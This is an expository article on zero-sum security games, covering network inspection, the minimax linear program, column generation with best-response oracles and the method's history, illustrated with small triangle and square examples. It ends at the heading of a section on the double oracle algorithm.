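# Approximate Nash equilibria of large zero-sum security games: column generation with approximate best responses

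## Security games and the linear program that solves them

A security game models a defender, who has too few resources to guard everything, and an attacker, who chooses where to strike. The defender might be a police force with a handful of checkpoints or a gas company with a few inspection drones. An attacker can learn the gaps in any fixed deployment, so the defender chooses a deployment at random and must find the best probabilities for doing so. If the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, the game is *zero-sum*, and these probabilities can be found by solving a linear program, which minimizes or maximizes a linear function under linear constraints.

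Solving this linear program directly works only in principle, because it has one variable for every possible deployment, and real instances have far more deployments than any computer can list. Column generation, a technique from operations research, avoids this by starting with a few deployments and adding others one at a time, each time choosing the one that does best against the attacker's current plan. Finding that deployment is itself a hard problem. A fast approximate search can replace the exact one, but the resulting equilibrium is then also approximate.

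### Where these games arise

The best-known cases come from air travel. In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use a program called ARMOR, which randomizes the checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. By January 2009 those checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles, according to Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*. A related program, IRIS, schedules undercover officers on international flights for the US Federal Air Marshal Service, which put it into limited use in October 2009. The US Coast Guard scheduled its patrols in the Port of Boston with a system called PROTECT and judged the deployment a success, according to *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*. Researchers have since modelled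 police patrols and checkpoints across whole city road networks, for example in *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (2025). Bahamondes Pizarro (2024), in *Strategic Resource Coordination for Detecting Illegal Activity*, gives further examples, including ports, where customs officers cannot open every container, and power, water and gas networks, where drones and ground crews cannot watch every segment.

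*IRIS*, by Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, considers simpler alternatives to game theory for randomizing a defender's schedule. If every target gets the same protection, the attacker goes for the most valuable one. Weighting the probabilities by target value works better, but an attacker who learns the weights will adjust to them. People who draw up "random" schedules by hand tend to fall into patterns. A game-theoretic model accounts for the attacker's reaction when computing the defender's probabilities.

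### The network inspection game

Bahamondes and Dahan (2024), in *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, set up a game of this sort for infrastructure networks. There are $n$ possible detector locations and $m$ possible targets. On a gas network, the locations could be compressor stations and the targets pipelines. A detector at location $v$ monitors a fixed set of targets, $C_v$, and these sets may overlap. It detects an attack on a target in $C_v$ with probability $p_v$, independently of the other detectors. The defender can place up to $r_D$ detectors, at most one per location, and the attacker can make up to $r_A$ attacks, at most one per target. Both players know the network, the detection probabilities and the limits $r_D$ and $r_A$, and they choose at the same time.

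Let $S$ be the set of locations that receive a detector and $T$ the set of targets that the attacker hits. The loss is the average number of attacks that slip through:

$$u(S,T)=\sum_{e\in T}\;\prod_{v\in S:\,e\in C_v}(1-p_v).$$

For each target $e$, the product multiplies the miss probabilities of the detectors that monitor $e$, and it equals 1 if there are none. The sum adds these products over the attacked targets. Suppose the attacker hits two pipes. Two detectors, with detection probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, monitor the first pipe, and nothing monitors the second. The first attack goes unnoticed with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the second with certainty, so the loss is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1.

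The game counts only undetected attacks, because a defender who notices an attack can respond and limit the damage. It counts them all equally, whether the pipe feeds a city or a village. Independent detection is probably the boldest assumption, since one storm can stop several neighbouring drones from detecting attacks. An earlier version of the game, in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* by Dahan, Sela and Amin, made the even stricter assumption that detectors never miss anything within their range.

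### Equilibrium in the triangle game

A very small instance is enough to show what solving such a game means. Picture a triangle whose corners A, B and C are the detector locations and whose sides ab, bc and ca are the targets. Each corner monitors, perfectly, the two sides that bear its letter. The defender has one detector and the attacker one attack. Wherever the detector stands, it misses only the opposite side, so the losses are:

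| Detector at | Attack on ab | Attack on bc | Attack on ca |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A *pure strategy* is one definite choice by a player: here a corner for the defender and a side for the attacker, and in the general game a whole placement $S$ or a whole set of targets $T$. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Let $\sigma^D_S$ be the probability that the defender plays $S$, and $\sigma^A_T$ the probability that the attacker plays $T$. The expected loss is then

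$$U(\sigma^D,\sigma^A)=\sum_S\sum_T \sigma^D_S\,\sigma^A_T\,u(S,T),$$

which the defender wants small and the attacker wants large.

A *best response* is a strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed strategy of the opponent. Some pure strategy is always a best response, because the loss from a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the losses from its pure strategies, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest of them. To test a mixed strategy, it is therefore enough to check it against the opponent's pure strategies.

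A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. In symbols, $(\sigma^{D*},\sigma^{A*})$ is an equilibrium if

$$U(\sigma^{D*},\sigma^{A})\;\le\;U(\sigma^{D*},\sigma^{A*})\;\le\;U(\sigma^{D},\sigma^{A*})$$

for every $\sigma^A$ and every $\sigma^D$. The left inequality means that the attacker cannot raise the loss by switching, and the right one that the defender cannot lower it.

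No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium in the triangle game. If the detector is always at A, the attacker hits bc, but then the defender would move the detector to B or C, and the attacker would switch to the side left unwatched. Suppose instead that the defender picks each corner with probability 1/3. Each side is then unwatched with probability 1/3, so the expected loss is 1/3 whatever the attacker does. If the attacker also picks each side with probability 1/3, the expected loss is 1/3 wherever the detector stands. Neither player can gain by switching, so these two mixed strategies form an equilibrium.

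It is also the only one. A defender who departs from equal probabilities must put more than 1/3 on some corner, and the attacker can then hit the opposite side and push the loss above 1/3. An attacker who departs from them must put less than 1/3 on some side, and the defender can leave that side unwatched. (It may seem odd that the attacker has to randomize at all, given that all three sides are equally good against a uniform defender. The attacker's probabilities matter because of what the defender would do if they were different.)

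### The minimax theorem and the two programs

A cautious defender assumes that the attacker will find the most damaging reply, and so picks the mixed strategy with the smallest worst-case loss, which limits the loss to $\min_{\sigma^D}\max_{\sigma^A}U(\sigma^D,\sigma^A)$. An equally cautious attacker can guarantee $\max_{\sigma^A}\min_{\sigma^D}U(\sigma^D,\sigma^A)$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers are equal, a result known as the minimax theorem. The number they share is called the *value* of the game, $V$. In the triangle game, $V=1/3$.

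The defender's half is a linear program:

$$\min_{\sigma^D,\,z}\; z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_S \sigma^D_S\,u(S,T)\le z\ \text{ for every } T,\qquad \sum_S\sigma^D_S=1,\qquad \sigma^D_S\ge 0.$$

The program has one variable $\sigma^D_S$ for each placement $S$, the probability of using it, and one extra variable $z$, an upper bound on the expected loss. The constraint for $T$ keeps the expected loss at or below $z$ if the attacker hits the targets in $T$. Checking pure attacks is enough, for the reason given above. The remaining constraints make the $\sigma^D_S$ a probability distribution. When $z$ is minimized, at least one attack has an expected loss equal to $z$.

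Every linear program has a partner, its *dual*, with a variable for each constraint of the original and a constraint for each variable. Here the dual is the attacker's problem:

$$\max_{\sigma^A,\,w}\; w\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_T \sigma^A_T\,u(S,T)\ge w\ \text{ for every } S,\qquad \sum_T\sigma^A_T=1,\qquad \sigma^A_T\ge 0.$$

Now $\sigma^A_T$ is the probability of attacking $T$, and $w$ is a lower bound on the loss. The constraint for $S$ ensures that the attacker gets at least $w$ when the defender plays $S$. Software that solves one program normally returns the solution of the other too, so computing the defender's strategy also gives the attacker's.

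For the triangle, the defender's constraints are $\sigma^D_C\le z$, $\sigma^D_A\le z$ and $\sigma^D_B\le z$. The three probabilities sum to 1, so the largest is at least 1/3, and so is $z$. In the attacker's program, each side's probability must be at least $w$, so $w\le 1/3$.

von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, derives the minimax theorem from this pair of programs. Take any $(\sigma^D,z)$ and $(\sigma^A,w)$ that satisfy their constraints. The expected loss $U(\sigma^D,\sigma^A)$ is an average of quantities that are all at most $z$, and also an average of quantities that are all at least $w$. Hence $w\le U(\sigma^D,\sigma^A)\le z$: no floor can rise above any ceiling. The strong duality theorem of linear programming closes the gap, because two such programs, if both have feasible solutions, have equal optimal values. Feasible solutions are easy to come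 by (take any mixed strategy and a generous ceiling or a low enough floor), and so the best ceiling and the best floor meet at $V$.

The inequality is useful well before the two sides meet. Any pair of strategies, however poor, traps the value:

$$\min_S U(S,\sigma^A)\;\le\;V\;\le\;\max_T U(\sigma^D,T).$$

If the defender in the triangle game plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the attacker plays uniformly, the expected loss is 1/3. The defender cannot reduce this against a uniform attacker, but the attacker can raise it to 0.4 by always hitting bc. So $V$ lies between 1/3 and 0.4, and the pair of strategies is an *approximate* Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain more than about 0.067, or a factor of 1.2, by switching alone. A solver that cannot find the exact equilibrium may still be able to certify an approximate one in this way.

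Conitzer (2016) notes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that a pair of strategies in a zero-sum game is an equilibrium exactly when each player's strategy maximizes that player's worst-case expected payoff. If a game has several equilibria, the defender can therefore use a strategy from any of them without needing to know which one the attacker is playing.

### When the attacker watches first

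The inspection game assumes that both players choose simultaneously, which is open to question. The airport systems instead assume that the attacker studies the defender's habits for weeks before striking. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Bahamondes Pizarro defends the simultaneous version for cases where the attacker does not know the defender's strategy, such as a smuggler who loads a container without knowing how likely an inspection is at the destination port, or a remote hacker who does not know the drone schedule.

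In a zero-sum game, the defender's optimal strategies are the same whether or not the attacker observes $\sigma^D$ before acting. An attacker who observes $\sigma^D$ will choose the attack that is worst for the defender, so the defender should minimize the worst-case loss, which is what the linear program above does. The solutions of that program are also the defender's equilibrium strategies in the simultaneous game.

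The attacker may learn the probabilities but must not see the day's draw. In the triangle game, an attacker who could see where the detector stood that morning would succeed every time.

Commitment can change the outcome if the game is not zero-sum. In Conitzer's example, the first player chooses Up or Down and the second chooses Left or Right. The payoffs, with the first player's listed first, are (1, 1) for Up and Left, (3, 0) for Up and Right, (0, 0) for Down and Left, and (2, 1) for Down and Right. With simultaneous moves, Up is better for the first player whatever the second player does, so the second player chooses Left and each gets 1. But if the first player can commit to playing Down slightly more than half the time, the second player does better by choosing Right, and the first player's average payoff is close to 2.5. Commitment helps here because it changes the second player's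 best reply to one that is better for the first player. It gives no such advantage in a zero-sum game, where the attacker's best reply is always the worst one for the defender.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out that deployed security games are not zero-sum. An attacker may care about the cost of an operation or its propaganda value, neither of which is simply the defender's loss with the sign reversed. They proved that the defender's Stackelberg strategy is still a Nash strategy in a broad class of such games, where a patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group. The result no longer holds once the attacker can hit several targets at once. The attacker in the inspection game can do that, so the equivalence holds there only because the game is zero-sum.

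The minimax strategy caps the expected number of undetected attacks at $V$ for every choice of targets within the attacker's budget, so the bound holds even if the defender has misjudged the attacker's motives. A defender who knew the true motives might do better than $V$.

### How large the program gets

The triangle game has three placements. The French gas grid, one of the networks that Bahamondes and Dahan study, has 828 possible detector locations and 964 pipelines. There are about $4.0\times10^{47}$ ways to place 25 detectors on it and about $1.6\times10^{41}$ sets of 20 pipelines to attack. The defender's program would need a variable for every placement and a constraint for every set of targets. Linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in their size, but as Conitzer remarks, one must first write the program down, and this one is too large for that.

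The number of possible patrol schedules explodes in the same way. Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, in *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*, consider 100 flights, ten air marshals and tours of three flights each. There are up to 100,000 such tours and, by simple counting, on the order of $10^{43}$ ways to assign the marshals to them.

In some security games, the probability of a guard at each site is enough to describe the defender's strategy. Tsai and Rathi's group give the example of three guards and ten sites, which makes 120 possible assignments. The payoff in their model depends only on whether the attacked site has a guard, so ten probabilities, one for each site, can replace the 120 probabilities for the assignments. The inspection game does not allow this because monitoring sets overlap. Suppose perfect detectors at locations X and Y both monitor the same pipe. If the defender tosses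 a coin each day and puts a detector at X or at Y, the pipe is always monitored. If the coin decides between detectors at both and detectors at neither, the pipe is unmonitored half the time. Each location has a detector with probability 1/2 under both plans, but an attack on the pipe produces an expected loss of 0 under the first and 1/2 under the second. The probabilities for single locations do not determine the loss, so the defender's strategy has to be a distribution over whole placements.

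Because the loss is a sum over attacked targets, the attacker's side of the program can be compressed. For the French grid, an equivalent program needs only 965 constraints besides the sign conditions, but it still has a variable for each of the $4.0\times10^{47}$ placements.

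## How column generation solves the game with a few strategies

The program for the French gas grid has far more variables than its 965 constraints. Such a program always has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than constraints, so the gas company needs a list of at most 965 placements, provided it can find the right ones. Column generation builds such a list one placement at a time, and when it stops, it has proved that no placement outside the list would improve the solution.

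### Why a short list is enough

We first turn every inequality into an equation by adding a *slack variable*, which measures the room left in that constraint. If an optimal solution has more positive variables than there are equations, some of these variables can shift together, in fixed proportions, while every equation still holds. The shift cannot change the objective, because otherwise shifting in one of the two directions would improve it, and the solution would not be optimal. We can therefore shift in a direction that shrinks some variable until a variable reaches zero. The solution is still optimal and has fewer positive variables. We repeat this until no such shift is possible.

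The result is a *basic solution*, which has no more positive variables than equations. The textbook *Optimizing with Column Generation* (2024) states the general theorem that a linear program with an optimal solution has a basic optimal solution.

The triangle game's program has four constraints, one for each side and one that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The equilibrium also has four positive variables: the probabilities of A, B and C, and the bound $z$.

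A version of this result predates column generation. According to Shapley's *On Determining the Full Set of Solutions of a Finite Game* (1951), every basic solution of a zero-sum game with a nonzero value comes from a square block of the payoff matrix that contains every row and column the two players use. So in such an equilibrium, neither player uses more pure strategies than the opponent has available. Shapley's example is a 4×4 game with a value of 3/2. The row player, who wants a high payoff, can guarantee 3/2 by mixing either the first two rows or the last two in equal proportions. A mixture of all four rows also works but isn't necessary.

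None of this says which placements to use. Trying all the possible short lists would take even longer than writing out the full program.

### The restricted master problem

Column generation starts from a short list $\mathcal I$ of placements and ignores all others, which amounts to fixing their probabilities at zero. The linear program limited to the list is the *restricted master problem*. If the attacker makes a single attack, it reads

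$$\min_{\sigma^D,\,z}\; z\quad\text{subject to}\quad z-\sum_{S\in\mathcal I}\sigma^D_S\,u(S,e)\ge 0\ \text{ for every target } e,\qquad \sum_{S\in\mathcal I}\sigma^D_S=1,\qquad \sigma^D_S\ge 0.$$

Its dual has a variable $\rho_e$ for each target's constraint and a variable $\nu$ for the constraint on the sum:

$$\max_{\rho,\,\nu}\;\nu\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(S,\rho)\ge\nu\ \text{ for every } S\in\mathcal I,\qquad \sum_e\rho_e=1,\qquad \rho_e\ge 0,$$

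where $U(S,\rho)=\sum_e\rho_e\,u(S,e)$ is the expected loss when the defender plays $S$ and the attacker hits each target $e$ with probability $\rho_e$.

In the smaller game where the defender may use only the placements on the list, these dual variables give the attacker's optimal plan, $\rho$, and the value of the game, $\nu$. By strong duality, $\nu$ equals the optimal $z$. Having fewer options cannot help the defender, so $\nu$ is never below $V$, the value of the full game.

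With several attacks, $\rho_e$ is the probability that $e$ is among the targets hit, and these probabilities can add up to as much as $r_A$. Bahamondes and Dahan's program for this case replaces $z$ with other variables, but its dual variables are still $\rho$ and $\nu$. The reduced cost of a placement and the rest of the argument are the same.

### The reduced cost of a placement

After solving the restricted master problem, the defender can use a placement's *reduced cost* to test whether adding it to the list could lower the loss. The reduced cost of a variable in a linear program is its objective coefficient minus the sum of its constraint coefficients, each weighted by that constraint's dual variable. A variable's constraint coefficients form a column of the constraint matrix, hence the name column generation.

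The variable $\sigma^D_S$ has coefficient 0 in the objective, $-u(S,e)$ in the constraint for target $e$, and 1 in the constraint on the sum. Its reduced cost is therefore

$$\bar c_S \;=\; 0-\Big(\sum_e\rho_e\,\big(-u(S,e)\big)+\nu\Big)\;=\;U(S,\rho)-\nu.$$

There is a direct way to see why this is the right quantity. Let the defender move a small probability $t$ to the new placement $S$ and scale down the current mixture to make room. The current mixture loses exactly $\nu$ against $\rho$. If the attacker sticks to $\rho$, the loss becomes

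$$(1-t)\,\nu+t\,U(S,\rho)\;=\;\nu+t\,\big(U(S,\rho)-\nu\big).$$

The reduced cost is the change in the loss per unit of probability moved to $S$. If it is negative, the defender gains by moving a little probability to $S$.

Once $S$ is on the list, the attacker can switch from $\rho$ to a new plan, which can only reduce the defender's gain. If the new optimal mixture gives $S$ probability $\sigma_S$, the restricted value falls by at most $\sigma_S$ times the absolute value of the reduced cost.

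Since $\nu$ is the same for every placement, the one with the lowest reduced cost is the one with the lowest $U(S,\rho)$. That is the defender's best response to $\rho$. Bahamondes and Dahan accordingly treat the *pricing problem*, the search for the column with the lowest reduced cost, as the defender's best response problem:

$$S^*\in\arg\min_{S:\,|S|\le r_D} U(S,\rho).$$

An ordinary linear programming solver checks variables one at a time, using a short calculation to see whether each would improve the solution. The French grid has too many placements for this to be practical. But each placement is a choice of at most $r_D$ locations, so an optimization method can search the placements without checking them all. This search procedure is called the *oracle*. The restricted master problem, which must also be solved, stays small as long as the list is short.

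### The loop

The whole method has four steps.

1. Put any placement on the list.
2. Solve the restricted master problem. The solver returns the defender's mixture $\sigma^D$, and also the attacker's plan $\rho$ and the value $\nu$.
3. Ask the oracle for a best response $S^*$ to $\rho$ among all placements, listed or not.
4. If $U(S^*,\rho)-\nu$ is negative, add $S^*$ to the list and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and return $\sigma^D$ and $\rho$.

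Column generation is easier to start in the inspection game than in most applications. A single placement gives a feasible solution, because $z$ can be as large as needed. For many linear programs, even one feasible solution is hard to find. *Optimizing with Column Generation* explains that the usual remedy is to add artificial variables with very large penalties in the objective.

### Why the result is an exact equilibrium

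Suppose the loop has stopped. The oracle's placement has the lowest loss against $\rho$ of all placements, and that loss is at least $\nu$. Hence

$$U(S,\rho)\ge\nu\quad\text{for every placement } S.$$

No mixture does better against $\rho$ than the best pure strategy, so none gets below $\nu$ either. On the other side, $\sigma^D$ satisfies the constraints of the restricted master problem, and so

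$$U(\sigma^D,e)\le\nu\quad\text{for every target } e.$$

The attacker therefore has no plan that raises the loss above $\nu$ while the defender plays $\sigma^D$. So $U(\sigma^D,\rho)$ is both at least $\nu$ and at most $\nu$, and must equal $\nu$. Neither player can gain by deviating, so $(\sigma^D,\rho)$ is a Nash equilibrium of the full game and $\nu=V$.

Only the first inequality involves placements outside the list. Its proof depends entirely on the oracle being correct when it reports that no placement has a loss below $\nu$. Failing to find such a placement does not prove the inequality.

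The loop must also stop eventually. The dual constrains every placement on the list to satisfy $U(S,\rho)\ge\nu$, so its reduced cost is zero or positive. A placement that enters has a negative reduced cost, so it cannot already be on the list. No placement can therefore enter twice, and there are finitely many placements. This argument only limits the number of rounds to the number of placements, but in practice the loop usually needs far fewer.

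### The triangle game, round by round

In the triangle game, a detector at A misses only the side bc, one at B misses only ca, and one at C misses only ab. If the list starts as {A}, the detector is always at A, so an attack on bc always succeeds and the restricted value is 1. The attacker's plan puts all its probability on bc. Against that plan, A has a loss of 1, while B and C both monitor bc, so each has a loss of 0 and a reduced cost of 0 − 1 = −1. The oracle may return either one, say B.

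With the list {A, B}, an attack on bc succeeds when the detector is at A, and an attack on ca succeeds when it is at B. The defender minimizes the larger of the two success probabilities by placing the detector at A half the time and at B half the time, which makes both probabilities 1/2.

The attacker's plan follows from the fact that every basic variable has reduced cost zero. For $\sigma^D_A$ and $\sigma^D_B$, this gives $\rho_{bc}=\nu$ and $\rho_{ca}=\nu$. For $z$, which has coefficient 1 in the objective and in each side's constraint, it gives $1-(\rho_{ab}+\rho_{bc}+\rho_{ca})=0$. The constraint for ab is slack because both listed corners monitor that side, so $\rho_{ab}=0$. Solving these equations gives $\nu=1/2$ and $\rho_{bc}=\rho_{ca}=1/2$. The attacker splits evenly between bc and ca, the two sides that the defender sometimes leaves open, and never chooses ab.

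A detector at C misses only ab, which the attacker's current strategy never uses, so its loss is 0 and its reduced cost is 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. Adding C to the list turns the restricted game into the full triangle game. Its solution is the uniform equilibrium, in which every corner has a loss of 1/3. No reduced cost is negative, so the loop stops.

| List | Restricted value $\nu$ | Attacker's plan (ab, bc, ca) | Best response | Its loss, a lower bound on $V$ | Its reduced cost |
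|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | B or C | 0 | −1 |
| {A, B} | 1/2 | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | C | 0 | −1/2 |
| {A, B, C} | 1/3 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | any corner | 1/3 | 0 |

In every round, the value of the game lies between the loss of the best response and the restricted value. These bounds are first 0 and 1, then 0 and 1/2, and finally both 1/3. Each time a strategy enters, the restricted value falls by the size of its reduced cost times the probability it receives. B enters with reduced cost −1 and receives probability 1/2, so the value falls by 1/2. C enters with reduced cost −1/2 and receives probability 1/3, so the value falls by 1/6.

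### Rounds that gain nothing

The loop does not always run as smoothly as it does on the triangle. One example is a square with corners A, B, C and D and sides ab, bc, cd and da, again with one perfect detector and one attack. A detector at any corner misses two sides. The value of the game is 1/2, and the defender can achieve it by placing the detector at one of the opposite corners A and C with equal probability.

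Suppose the list starts as {A}. The restricted value is 1, and the attacker has more than one optimal plan because bc and cd are both unmonitored. If the solver returns the plan that always hits bc, then B and C tie as best responses because both monitor bc. If the oracle returns B, the list becomes {A, B}, which leaves cd unmonitored. The attacker switches to cd, so the restricted value stays at 1 even though B had a reduced cost of −1.

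The next best response is C or D. If C enters, the value drops to 1/2, and the defender's optimal mixture gives B probability zero. The loop may still continue, because the attacker has several optimal plans against {A, B, C}, and one of them attacks cd and da with probability 1/2 each. D monitors both sides, so against that plan its loss is 0 and its reduced cost is −1/2, and it enters too. The loop can then stop, with the value and defender mixture unchanged from the previous round.

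In that last round the defender's strategy was already optimal, but the attacker's plan was not yet good enough to prove it. If the solver had returned the uniform plan, every corner would have had a loss of 1/2 and the loop would have stopped at once. The number of rounds depends on how the solver breaks ties, which the theory does not specify.

### Where the method comes from

Column generation predates its use in security games. It is usually traced to Ford and Fulkerson (1958), who studied how to send as much of several commodities as possible through a network with limited capacities in *A Suggested Computation for Maximal Multi-Commodity Network Flows*. They gave each path through the network its own variable, but even a modest network has far too many paths to list. To avoid listing them, they treated the dual variables as lengths of the network's links. A path can improve the current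 plan if its total length is below 1, so a shortest-path search finds a useful column or proves that none exists.

For a network with 100 links and 20 commodities, Ford and Fulkerson estimated that their formulation would need 100 equations, compared with roughly 1,100 for the conventional one. They had tried the method by hand on only a few small problems, and said that experiments would have to show whether it was practical.

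Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, generalized the idea to large linear programs made of several parts. A coordinator sets prices, the manager of each part responds with the best proposal at those prices, and the coordinator finds the best mix of old and new proposals, which yields new prices. Dantzig and Wolfe compared a proposal to a pure strategy in game theory. In the inspection game the correspondence is exact, with the attack probabilities as prices, placements as proposals, and the defender's mixed strategy as the mix.

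The classic example of column generation is the cutting-stock problem, in which a mill has to cut ordered lengths from standard stock at the lowest cost. The linear program has one variable, or column, for each way of cutting a piece of stock. In *A Linear Programming Approach to the Cutting-Stock Problem*, Gilmore and Gomory (1961) explain that instead of searching a vast collection of columns, "we simply create a useful column by solving an auxiliary problem". The auxiliary problem is a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the pieces with the highest total value at current prices that fit into the stock length.

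They also saw that any column that improves the solution will do, so they first tried a quick rule that fills the stock with the pieces worth most per unit of length. They did an exact calculation only when the rule found nothing. In their worked example, with orders for lengths 2, 3 and 4 and stock of lengths 5, 6 and 9, the quick rule finds five useful patterns in a row but misses a sixth, so using it alone would have ended the search too soon. The missed pattern cuts a 9 into a 2, a 3 and a 4, which together are worth 10⅓ at the current prices, against a cost of 10. The quick rule would have cut two 4s, worth exactly 10, and wasted the rest.

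The same holds for the defender. A fast, approximate oracle can generate most of the strategies without harming the final result, as long as an exact oracle confirms at the end that no other strategy would improve the defender's payoff. That check is impossible when the exact oracle is too slow to run even once.

Nemhauser (2012), in *Column Generation for Linear and Integer Programming*, could not find the term "column generation" in any of these early papers and traced it to a 1969 article on ship scheduling. By Nemhauser's account, the method's first practical application appeared in Gilmore and Gomory's 1963 follow-up, which described a version already in routine use at a large paper mill.

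Column generation is older than Ford and Fulkerson's work. In *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)*, Uchoa and Sadykov (2024) found a complete column generation algorithm in a Russian book on cutting industrial materials. The book grew out of work at a Leningrad railway car plant in 1948 and 1949. Leonid Kantorovich, who later shared a Nobel prize for work on linear programming, supervised the work at the plant, and Viktor Zalgaller did most of it.

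One of the book's examples cuts pieces of lengths 1400, 950 and 650 from bars of length 5000. Each finished article needs two pieces of the first length, four of the second and one of the third. Kantorovich and Zalgaller start from patterns that cut only one length each, compute the dual variables, solve a knapsack problem to find a better pattern, and swap it in. The average number of bars per article falls from about 1.61 to 1.5, and solving another knapsack problem then shows that no other pattern would improve it. They had no computer, so they solved the knapsack problems graphically, by sliding a chart on a semi-transparent sheet over a second copy of the same chart.

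They called the dual variables "indices". Uchoa and Sadykov suspect that the bland name was deliberate, because dual variables behave like prices and Soviet planners had condemned Kantorovich's earlier work partly for that reason. The book remained almost unknown in the West and seems to have had no influence on the later papers.

Researchers on security games took the method from operations research. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the technique used for most such games and calls the pricing step the "defender oracle". In the simplest game, where each guard can protect any one target, the defender's program is small enough to solve directly. If the attacker may learn whether one target has a guard, and any target might be the one that leaks, the probabilities of guarding single targets are no longer enough. The oracle's problem is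 then NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all its instances in polynomial time. If only a small fixed set of targets can leak, Xu and colleagues give an algorithm that solves it in polynomial time.

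## When the attacker also has too many strategies

Column generation reduces the number of defender strategies in the linear program, but the program still has a constraint for every possible set of attacks, and there can be just as many of these. If the total loss is the sum of the losses at each target, one attack probability per target can replace the distribution over sets. Otherwise, the algorithm can also keep a list of attacker strategies and add to it step by step, as it does for the defender.

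### One probability per target

The *marginal probability* $\rho_e$ of an attack on target $e$ is the total probability of all the sets that contain $e$:

$$\rho_e=\sum_{T:\,e\in T}\sigma^A_T.$$

The loss from a set of attacks is the sum of the losses from the single attacks. Collecting the terms that belong to each target gives

$$U(\sigma^D,\sigma^A)=\sum_T\sigma^A_T\sum_{e\in T}U(\sigma^D,e)=\sum_e\rho_e\,U(\sigma^D,e).$$

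The expected loss therefore depends on the attacker's strategy only through $\rho$. Suppose one attacker hits pipes 1 and 2 on half of all days and pipes 3 and 4 on the rest, while another hits pipes 1 and 3 on half of all days and pipes 2 and 4 on the rest. Each pipe is attacked with marginal probability 1/2 under both plans, so they do the same expected damage against any given defender strategy.

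Each entry of $\rho$ is a probability, so it must lie between 0 and 1. The entries sum to the expected number of attacks, which cannot exceed the attacker's budget $r_A$. Bahamondes and Dahan use the fact that every vector meeting these two conditions comes from some mixed strategy.

A simple construction shows why. The attacker lays the targets end to end along a line, giving target $e$ a segment of length $\rho_e$, so the total length is at most $r_A$. The attacker then draws a number $t$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and attacks the targets whose segments contain the points $t, t+1, \dots, t+r_A-1$. No segment is longer than 1, so no target is attacked twice, and target $e$ is attacked with probability equal to its segment's length, $\rho_e$.

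With two attacks and three pipes whose marginal probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the segments run from 0 to 0.8, from 0.8 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 2. If $t$ is below 0.5, the attacker hits pipes 1 and 2. If it is between 0.5 and 0.8, the attacker hits pipes 1 and 3, and above 0.8, pipes 2 and 3. These three pairs have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which reproduce the original marginals. The chosen set changes only when one of the points passes the end of a segment, so the plan needs at most $m+1$ different sets for $m$ targets. For the French grid, 964 numbers describe the attacker's strategy completely.

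### The program with m + 1 constraints

Fix the defender's strategy, and let $q_e=\sum_S\sigma^D_S\,u(S,e)$ be the probability that an attack on $e$ goes undetected. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_\rho\;\sum_e\rho_e\,q_e\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_e\rho_e\le r_A,\qquad 0\le\rho_e\le 1.$$

Its solution is easy to see: hit the $r_A$ targets with the largest $q_e$. The defender, however, has to minimize this maximum, and a minimum over a maximum is not yet a linear program. Duality turns the inner maximum into a minimum with the same value. With a dual variable $\gamma$ for the budget and $\lambda_e$ for the limit of one attack on $e$, the dual is

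$$\min_{\gamma,\lambda}\;r_A\gamma+\sum_e\lambda_e\quad\text{subject to}\quad\gamma+\lambda_e\ge q_e\ \text{ for every } e,\qquad\gamma,\lambda_e\ge 0.$$

Suppose three pipes have $q=(0.9,\,0.6,\,0.5)$ and the attacker can attack two of them. The attacker hits the first two, for a loss of 1.5. In the dual, $\gamma=0.6$ and $\lambda=(0.3,\,0,\,0)$ satisfy the constraints and give $2\times0.6+0.3=1.5$. Here $\gamma$ acts as a base value for each attack, and $\lambda_e$ is the extra loss from hitting an especially exposed target.

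Now both players' choices sit under one minimization, and writing out $q_e$ gives Bahamondes and Dahan's program:

$$\min_{\sigma^D,\lambda,\gamma}\;r_A\gamma+\sum_e\lambda_e\quad\text{subject to}\quad\gamma+\lambda_e\ge\sum_S\sigma^D_S\,u(S,e)\ \text{ for every } e,\qquad\sum_S\sigma^D_S=1,$$

with all variables except possibly the $\sigma^D_S$ of unlisted placements free to be positive and none allowed to be negative. There is one constraint per target and one for the sum of the probabilities, hence the 965 for the French grid, and the number does not grow with the attacker's budget. With a single attack, $\lambda$ can be zero and $\gamma$ plays the part of $z$ in the earlier program. The line construction turns the dual variables $\rho_e$ into an attack plan.

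If no two monitoring sets overlap, the loss also adds up over detectors, and the defender's side shrinks in the same way. Bahamondes and Dahan showed in earlier work that the game then reduces to a kind of hide-and-seek, which they solve in time proportional to $n^2$ for $n$ locations, without column generation.

### The double oracle algorithm

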